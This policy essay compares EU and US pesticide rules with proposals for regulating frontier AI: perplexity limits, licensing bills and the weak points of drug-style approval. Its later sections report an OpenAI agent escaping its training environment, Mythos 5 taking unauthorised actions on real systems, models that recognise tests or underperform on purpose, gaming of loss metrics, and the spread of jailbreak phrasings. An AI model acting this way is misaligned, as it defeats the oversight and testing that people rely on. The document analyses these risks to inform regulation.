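The last row covers three overlapping classes, which the European Parliament and Council defined with numbers. One class is for substances that persist, accumulate in living things and are toxic. A pesticide meets the persistence test if, for example, half of it remains in soil after 120 days. It meets the accumulation test if its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 2,000 times that in the water. The EU bars a pesticide under this class only if it meets all three tests. If it meets two, the EU can approve it as a "candidate for substitution", which countries should replace where a safer alternative would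 work.

A numerical limit can separate nearly identical substances. About 12% of a pesticide remains in soil after a year whether its half-life is 119 days or 121, but only the pesticide with the 121-day half-life counts as persistent. Ordinary variation between soils could put the same substance on either side of the limit.

### The exceptions

Exposure counts as negligible only if people use the product in closed systems or other conditions that exclude human contact, and if residues in food stay below a default limit, normally 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. A poison in a bait box might qualify, but a fungicide sprayed over a potato field could hardly do so. Before the law passed, *List of CMR12ED plus list of CMR3*, from the anti-pesticide campaign group PAN Europe, predicted that the rat poison warfarin would gain approval because of how people apply it.

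The second exception is for a pesticide that farmers need to control "a serious danger to plant health". The application must include evidence that no other method, including non-chemical ones, would work. Approval lasts five years at most, and countries that use the pesticide must draw up a plan to phase it out.

Countries can also authorise an unapproved pesticide for 120 days in an emergency. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they could not use this power to allow seeds treated with insecticides that the EU had expressly banned for treating seeds.

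### Weighing benefits in the United States

The EPA registers a pesticide if it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The law defines these as unreasonable risks to people or the environment, taking into account economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. Residues in food must meet the separate "reasonable certainty" standard of 1996, which mostly excludes benefits. The company has the burden of persuasion, including when the EPA later tries to cancel the registration.

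But the default changes once a product is on sale, because it normally stays on sale until the EPA finishes the case against it. In 2013 the EPA told the maker of DCPA, a weedkiller used on broccoli and onions, to study its effects on the thyroid glands of unborn animals. The study, which the company supplied in 2022, showed harm at low doses, and the EPA suspended all sales in August 2024. For most of those 11 years, DCPA was on sale without the study, even though the company had the burden of proof.

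The fungicide mancozeb shows how differently the two systems can treat the same substance. ECHA's experts concluded that it belonged in category 1B for harm to reproduction, and EFSA found that it disrupted hormones. Farmers sprayed it on open fields, so exposure was not negligible. In December 2020 the Commission refused to renew its approval, which ended every ordinary use in the EU. The EPA judged mancozeb crop by crop, and in 2024 it proposed to end its use on grapes, because of the risk to people who handle treated vines, but to keep many other uses with new restrictions.

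Mancozeb might have lost much of its European market even without the cut-offs, because EFSA also estimated that exposure would exceed safe levels for several crops. But under Europe's cut-offs, no evidence about a particular crop could have kept it on the market unless the company had qualified for an exception.

### Glyphosate

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classed the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer.

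The usual explanation is that IARC and EFSA answered different questions. IARC assesses whether something can cause cancer, and its groups rank the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the danger. Processed meat, for example, is in the same top group as tobacco, though tobacco kills far more people. EFSA also has to decide how much people can safely consume. It set the acceptable daily intake of glyphosate at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 30 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

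That explanation is incomplete, because the cut-off for carcinogens meant that EFSA also had to answer the hazard question, and it disagreed with IARC. IARC relied on public studies, including some of commercial weedkillers with other ingredients, while EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished company studies. They also interpreted some mouse tumours differently. IARC gave weight to tumours becoming more common as the dose rose, while EFSA gave weight to the lack of a significant difference between individual dose groups and the controls.

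ECHA, which advises on the EU's classifications, decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classing glyphosate as a carcinogen. Member states then failed to reach the majority needed to renew or refuse its approval, so the decision fell to the Commission, which renewed the approval for ten years in November 2023.

IARC's "probably carcinogenic" rating corresponds roughly to category 1B. If ECHA had agreed with IARC, the EU would have had to refuse glyphosate unless an exception applied. In the United States, the same finding would have led regulators to weigh doses and benefits.

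### How much the cut-offs removed

It is hard to say how many pesticides the cut-offs have taken off the market, because companies sometimes stop supporting a substance that they expect to fail, and the Commission often gives several grounds for a refusal, as it did for mancozeb. Before the law passed, PAN Europe counted 17 hormone disruptors among the 507 substances then on sale, or 3.4%, close to the Commission's estimate of about 3%. Both figures were forecasts, made before the EU adopted its current criteria for identifying hormone disruptors in 2018. Recent refusals include the weedkillers metribuzin in 2024 and flufenacet in 2025, after EFSA found that both disrupt hormones.

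The Commission evaluated the law in 2020 and concluded that it protected people and the environment but that reviews often ran late. If a review is late through no fault of the company, the Commission extends the existing approval. So a pesticide that would fail a cut-off can stay on sale for years until its review is finished.

### The proposal to end expiry dates

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's food and feed laws in a package called Omnibus X. *X Marks The Spot* (Thin, 2026), a critical newsletter article, reports a summary of the package by Martin Dermine, director of PAN Europe. By his account, most pesticide approvals would have no end date, whereas companies now generally have to reapply every 10 to 15 years. Economic reasons could justify exceptions for banned substances such as hormone disruptors. Countries could also let farmers use a highly toxic pesticide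 for up to three years after a ban if there was no alternative.

Ending the expiry dates would probably matter most. Now, a company that wants to keep selling a pesticide must show that the product still meets the criteria in light of new research. If approvals never expired, the authorities would have to find a reason to reopen a case, and the pesticide would stay on sale until they did. The cut-offs would remain in the law, but officials would apply them to old substances less often. In the package's defence, routine reviews take up staff who could be examining more worrying substances, some of which already stay on sale because their reviews are late.

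Farming interests have stressed crop yields. PAN Europe's *Parliamentary hearing on Food & Feed Safety Omnibus* (2026) reports that speakers at a September hearing argued that farmers need more pesticides because pests are becoming resistant. PAN Europe replied that heavy pesticide use causes the resistance. Both claims can be true, since a farmer with only one effective chemical left will use it heavily.

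Member states agreed their negotiating position on 30 September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026), they would push for "technical zero" limits, roughly the lowest level a laboratory can reliably measure, on residues of the most hazardous pesticides. PAN Europe objected in *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) that the text still lengthened approvals and widened the exceptions. Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026) reports that in November, 52 scientific and medical societies asked for an independent assessment of the health risks, and the European Parliament put off its vote until 2027.

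### Should a regulator use cut-offs?

With a cut-off, as with the Delaney Clause, the regulator does not have to argue over every estimate of exposure, such as how far spray drifts from each crop or whether workers wear gloves in hot weather. Chemists also know early on which properties to avoid.

The drawback is similar too, since a ban that ignores exposure may push farmers towards a more dangerous replacement. The EU's exceptions deal with this better than the Delaney Clause does, but they are narrow.

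Defenders of risk assessment add that cut-offs don't end disputes but only move them to classification. The dispute over glyphosate's cancer category, which lasted years and involved several agencies, supports this. Still, one argument about whether a chemical causes cancer is easier to settle than dozens about spray drift and protective gloves, and the answer is useful for other laws. But the whole decision then depends on that answer, and the evidence may not clearly separate category 1B from category 2.

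### Perplexity as a cut-off for AI

A capability threshold for AI is a hazard test because it depends on what a model can do, while a judgement that also counts safeguards is a risk test. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed an industry-wide threshold, and Anthropic's reply raised some of the problems that also arise in classifying pesticides.

OpenAI's measure was *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of $N$ tokens,

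$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called *pretraining loss*, because developers use it to track *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

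Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

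The exact limit would matter less than it once did. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, then proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This combines the two approaches, since a developer would have to stop at each limit, as under a hazard test, but could continue if its safeguards were sufficient, as under a risk test. The developer would have the burden of persuasion,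 but the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea, published the company's own scores and listed three drawbacks.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward it for solving problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, cites Kaplan's figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on a broad measure of ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

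Developers could also make their loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives any text with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler version would be to give a probability of one in a billion to 1% of the correct tokens. This would raise the model's log-perplexity by about 0.2, which is more than a year of progress at the 2026 rate.

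Kaplan's third objection was that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another point from Anthropic's reply, that developers could spend the wait finding better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

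Even honest scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the values of $-\ln p_i$ adding up to 28 for each. If one splits the passage into 40 tokens and the other into 50, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56. It is fairly easy to fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead and using the same test passages for every company.

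Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because the limit would slow development and could be improved later. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train models further to bring out hidden abilities. That seems right, since without auditors each company would in effect classify its own model.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Europe's test for persistent pesticides also combines several measures, but it bars a pesticide only if it fails all of them. Stopping an AI model that fails any one measure would be safer, because otherwise a developer could pass by manipulating only the model's loss.

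An AI rule could also copy the exception for closed systems and let a developer exceed the limit with a model it keeps isolated. But the developer would have to prove that the isolation works, and isolation can fail. Constantin reports that in September an OpenAI agent broke out of the restricted environment used for its training, and that the company temporarily stopped work on its strongest models.

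## Who has to prove what about frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

As of December 2026, no American or European law requires a developer to prove that an AI model is safe before releasing it. People in the industry have called for such a law since 2023, and members of Congress have now drafted one. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has made Anthropic withdraw models from public use and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch, without publishing a standard for either company to meet.

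### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a safety review like the FDA's before widespread release. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

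The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a study of the FDA in August 2024. The study argued that the most useful lesson was how the FDA gets companies to produce information, and that this mattered beyond the safety of any one product. "Certified Safe", a paper by Cole Salvador from the same month, drew on aircraft certification as well as drug approval. It proposed that only developers of the largest models should need permission, first before training and again before release. The first permission could prevent harm from a model that escapes or is stolen before release, but the regulator would have to decide whether to grant it before there was a model to test.

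California came closest to passing a law of this kind. In 2024 its legislature voted to bar developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The White House took up the idea in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit serious software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which new models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Taken literally, this would have applied the 1962 drug law to AI.

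### Executive Order 14409

The order President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Trump cancelled the signing of that version, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* stresses that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or pre-clearance.

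Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary review process, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The test determines which models the scheme covers. On paper, the government can produce evidence about a model if the developer agrees, but the developer decides whether to release the model. If the government finds a problem or doesn't finish its review in time, nothing in the order stops the release.

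CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. In August a group of senators argued that a rigorous process required legislation (Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

### Does licensing already exist in practice?

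Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In practice this meant withdrawing Fable 5 from the public altogether (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

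On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic and will hesitate to refuse a request.

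In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, still described approval before release as the administration's current approach, so the evidence for a general system goes beyond two cases in a month. If this is licensing, it is unlike drug licensing, where a company knows what it has to prove, when the FDA is supposed to answer and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had seen it.

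The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

The closest precedent is the seizure of Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. The FDA had to rely on a rule about the word "elixir", and Commerce similarly used an export law to deal with a model it thought dangerous. Congress gave the FDA proper authority the year after the elixir deaths, but it has been slower with AI. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Hashim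 and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### What European and state law require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must substantiate the argument. Otherwise it must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can comply by following an industry code, which relaxes some duties for models "similarly safe" to an older one.

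Under the AI Act, developers do not have to wait for approval. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, impose fines and order a developer to restrict or recall a model. The Act divides the burden of proof similarly to REACH, though REACH lists the tests a company must run and the AI Act leaves developers much more choice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Illinois also requires an outside audit, but developers pay their auditors, and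 Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble.

Under these laws the developer largely sets its own standard, unlike a food company making a GRAS decision. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework. A developer can comply by promising little and may be penalized if it breaks more ambitious promises, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

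### Can the government block a release without a court?

The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

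Suppose the Secretary believes a new model is about to help someone attack a power grid. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary, or an official the Secretary picks, also runs the hearing.

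The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Until the Secretary replaces it with a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges, so the model could be off the market for all of that time before any judge looked at the evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was "arbitrary" or "capricious", a test that is generally easier for an agency to pass than the "substantial evidence" test that the EPA failed over asbestos.

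So the government has the burden of persuasion, as OSHA has had since the benzene case. The developer can release the model without permission until the government issues an order, but the model then stays off the market while the two sides argue.

The July bill would also have made this the only way the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not have repeated the June export controls on that ground, though it could have tried to cite another.

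For less urgent dangers, the bill relies on government-licensed outside assessors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain one. The assessor would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as the EPA weighs a pesticide's benefits against its harms. A model expected to save 1,000 lives through medical research could pass despite a 1% chance of contributing to 50,000 deaths, because the expected loss is 500 lives. Failing the assessment would not in itself stop a release.

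### Stronger bills

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the July version, has not formally joined the new one. Hashim and colleagues compare the new version with two other bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The July version would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

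Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug law because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft whose sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of these rules would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

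Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress will have to start again on any bill it doesn't pass before January.

### What the developers asked for

OpenAI published a plan for a federal law in the week of Trump's order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, shows that the plan would make testing by CAISI compulsory but give CAISI no power to stop a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The 1976 law on new chemicals also let a company go ahead if the EPA missed its deadline, but the EPA could restrict a chemical if it acted in time. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model that CAISI had found dangerous, and would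 mainly risk bad publicity and lawsuits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter rules the following week. He wanted compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wrote that the release of models that fall short "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). Khan compares this proposal to aircraft certification. Two days after Amodei's call, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models.

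Amodei's November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", went further. It proposes evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait resembles the 30-day period before a drug trial, when the FDA can order a hold.

| Instrument | Who produces evidence | Who decides | Standard | Default | Nearest precedent |
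|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Government, if the developer shares the model | Developer | None published | Release | Voluntary GRAS notices |
| June 2026 export controls | Government | Commerce Department | None published | Access until Commerce acts | Elixir seizure, 1937 |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Developer, though the Commission can intervene | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Release | REACH |
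| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developer, plus an auditor in Illinois | Developer | Mostly the developer's own framework | Release | GRAS decisions, but published |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developer, plus an assessor for the largest | Developer, or Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release until the Secretary acts | OSHA after the benzene case |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Government safety standards | Release unless blocked | US drugs, 1938 |
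| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent assessors | Federal regulator | Set by the regulator | No release | US drugs since 1962 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI and developer | Developer | None that blocks release | Release after the deadline | New US chemicals, 1976 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developer and outside testers | Government | "High standards of safety" | No release if the model fails | Aircraft certification |
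| Amodei, November 2026 | Developer, outside testers, resident evaluators | Government, for risky training | Risk from the training | Proceed after a wait | FDA holds on drug trials |

All the instruments in force let a developer release a model without permission. Only the MONITOR Act would clearly make silence a refusal.

### Delay

The most common objection to requiring approval is that it would hold back useful models and help China catch up. Strict drug rules kept some good medicines off the market, and a developer could have a better model before a ten-month review like the FDA's was finished. Delay can also reduce safety, because a model that finds software flaws can help people fix them.

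But reviewing an AI model need not take that long. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch 12 days after the limited one. Developers can also give a model to defenders while the public waits, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The objection is harder to answer if the agency is short of staff. Khan warns that the force of OpenAI's scheme would depend on CAISI's capacity, and under the MONITOR Act a backlog would keep models off the market.

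### Advantage to large firms

Critics also suspect that the leading developers want rules that only they can afford to follow. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Khan describes audits and tests before release as a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the leaders.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would apply only to firms that could easily pay for an assessor. The drawback is that a small developer could build a dangerous model without an assessor, although the July bill would still make it publish a report and let the Secretary stop it in an emergency.

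Exemptions don't prevent big developers from shaping the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its testing methods with the companies whose models it will test. Khan argues that the government could instead acquire the expertise and test the models on its own, which seems feasible because there are only about five frontier developers.

### Speech rights

Requiring approval before an AI model's release may also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to get a state board's approval for each film. It held that the censor must prove that a film is not protected speech, and that a court must be able to decide quickly. If publishing an AI model counts as speech in the same way, a law that makes the developer prove safety would face a serious constitutional challenge.

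Courts have come close to applying this idea to software. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided again. Courts can also block laws that only require disclosure. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content.

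Defenders of approval can reply that a model takes actions as well as expressing opinions. A rule against releasing a model that can break into a power grid is meant to prevent the break-in, whatever opinions the model might express. This reply is strongest for a model that runs on a company's servers and acts as an agent, and weakest for a researcher who publishes a model's code and weights for others to study. Disclosure rules are easier to defend when they require test results than when they require a company's views on a disputed risk.

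The FRONTIER Act would fare better under *Freedman* than drug-style approval would, because it puts the burden on the government. Its weak point is the 45-day period when a developer could bring a constitutional challenge but could not ask a court to review the strength of the Secretary's evidence.

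## Where AI differs from drugs and chemicals

Drug approval works partly because of what drugs are like and who makes them. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out the features that drug approval relies on and ask how many of them frontier AI shares. They call the FDA's system *approval regulation*, in which the regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

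Testing requirements and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. A company follows the regulator's testing methods because it can't sell the product without acceptable results, and the regulator needs those results to decide sensibly. A drug company also has reason to keep the FDA's trust because it has other drugs in development. This incentive could be stronger for AI developers, which release new models every few months.

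In such a system, the regulator needs to be able to identify products and companies, recognize and measure harms, and observe testing and development. Frontier AI in 2026 meets some of these conditions much better than others.

### Can a regulator see who is building what?

The companies that train frontier models are easy to identify for now, because there are only about five. Carpenter and Ezell expected high costs to keep the number small, but they warned that cheaper training methods could let many smaller organisations train such models. The company that sells an AI product often did not train the model. A start-up might build a medical assistant by adding its own tools to another company's model, but lack the expertise or inside information to test the result. The FDA deals with a single sponsor for each drug, whereas an AI regulator might have to hold the developer responsible for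 the model and the start-up responsible for what it added.

AI development is harder to observe than drug development. An AI developer can profit from a secret model by using it for its own research, whereas a drug company can't make much money from a secret drug because insurers won't pay for it. But training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, and the companies that own data centres could report the largest training runs to a regulator.

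This would not reveal training in other countries, and developers might move to wherever the rules are weakest. Carpenter and Ezell agree that this matters more for AI than for drugs, but they point out that Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States and later tightened them.

AI tests are also easier for outsiders to miss than drug trials. An American drug trial involves an application to the FDA, an ethics board and usually several hospitals. An AI developer can test a model 20 times and publish only the most reassuring result. Even an invited reviewer may struggle to interpret the evidence. Most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was redacted, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

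Regulators can see drug trials largely because the law requires companies to report them, and a law could also require AI developers to register their tests in advance. Even with drugs, the FDA's information is far from complete. Carpenter and Ezell cite Moore and Furberg's study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. Poor visibility into AI testing is therefore a reason to include reporting duties in an AI law, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison with drugs.

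### Harms that nobody has counted

Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, how to detect the damage and roughly how often it happens. No such record exists for the worst harms that AI might cause. Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI.

AI developers rely heavily on *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. This mostly finds dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

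An approval system can prevent a harm that nobody has foreseen. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide before doctors had linked it to birth defects, because the company's safety evidence was poor and there were reports of nerve damage. She didn't need to estimate the chance of birth defects, because the company had to show that the drug was safe and hadn't.

Not knowing the rates therefore weakens any rule that depends on a numerical margin, such as the one for diabetes drugs. It is less of a problem for a rule that refuses permission when the evidence is poor, although such a rule will also block some harmless models.

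### A molecule stays the same

Unlike a drug, which is the same molecule in every pill, an AI model can change after its tests, because a developer can train it further and users can connect it to new tools. Either change can make it more dangerous, as the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores showed.

Regulators can pool evidence about a product when everyone uses the same version. If 10,000 patients take a drug and 20 develop liver damage, the rate is 0.2%. If 10,000 companies use an AI model with different tools and instructions, 20 incidents might all come from one unusual combination, and the average would overstate the risk for everyone else.

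A seemingly minor change in training can affect a model's alignment. Anthropic trained two versions of its Claude Mythos 5 model, one with exercises that rewarded giving up on an impossible task instead of forcing a way through, and one without. Anthropic left the exercises out of the second version partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

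For a model that runs on the developer's servers, this difference only changes the form of approval. The FDA approves a drug together with its manufacturing process, and the company must go back to the agency before making a major change. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model together with its tools and safeguards. It would still have to decide which changes are major, and Anthropic's experience suggests that tests may not reveal which ones are.

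The difference is more serious for a downloadable model, because approval would cover only the version released. The regulator would also have to consider how people could modify it.

### Results that depend on the tester

Two competent laboratories that give the same dose of a poison to the same strain of rat should get similar results, but two competent teams testing the same AI model can get very different results, because so much depends on how each team elicits the model's capabilities.

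Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind the claim that a model is safe because it failed a set of tests. The testers must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. The tests must be good enough substitutes for the dangerous task that a model that fails them can't do it. And the testers must have brought out everything the model can do.

They think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, because the testers only have to do better than human attackers. A developer can give its testers an advantage by letting them train the model further and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. This resembles feeding rats far more of an additive than people eat. (The tests also have to be large enough, since a small one proves little.)

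Testers have no comparable advantage over a model that might cause harm without being told to, because it could find a method no person would think of or underperform in tests on purpose.

Because AI safety tests depend on how well testers elicit a model's capabilities, the drug and chemical precedents are weaker for misuse and come close to failing for harm that a model might choose to cause. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, let outside experts judge them, and halt development if the defence is inadequate. Developers would then bear the burden of persuasion for their testing methods as well as for their models.

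### Products that recognise a test

A chemical's effects don't depend on whether it is being tested, but an AI model's behavior might. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported increasing signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well only during tests, passing any number of them wouldn't show that it is safe.

Regulators have dealt before with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce pollution properly only during them. Outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and European regulators later added road tests.

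AI testers could also use more realistic conditions, but this can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on real systems.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A regulator learns something from terrible behaviour in a test even if the model detected signs that the situation was artificial, but perfect behaviour has to be backed by other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves when there are no signs of a test.

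### Users who want the harm

Patients don't try to make a drug harm them, so its side effects in a trial are a reasonable guide to its side effects after approval. Some AI users, however, want to cause harm. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse.

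Attackers look for whatever the tests missed and can share what they find. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in ten million, when a user phrases a request in a particular way. If this only happened by accident, it would usually be rare enough to ignore. But once somebody publishes the phrasing, every attacker can use it every time. The rate measured before release would then be almost useless for predicting the rate afterwards.

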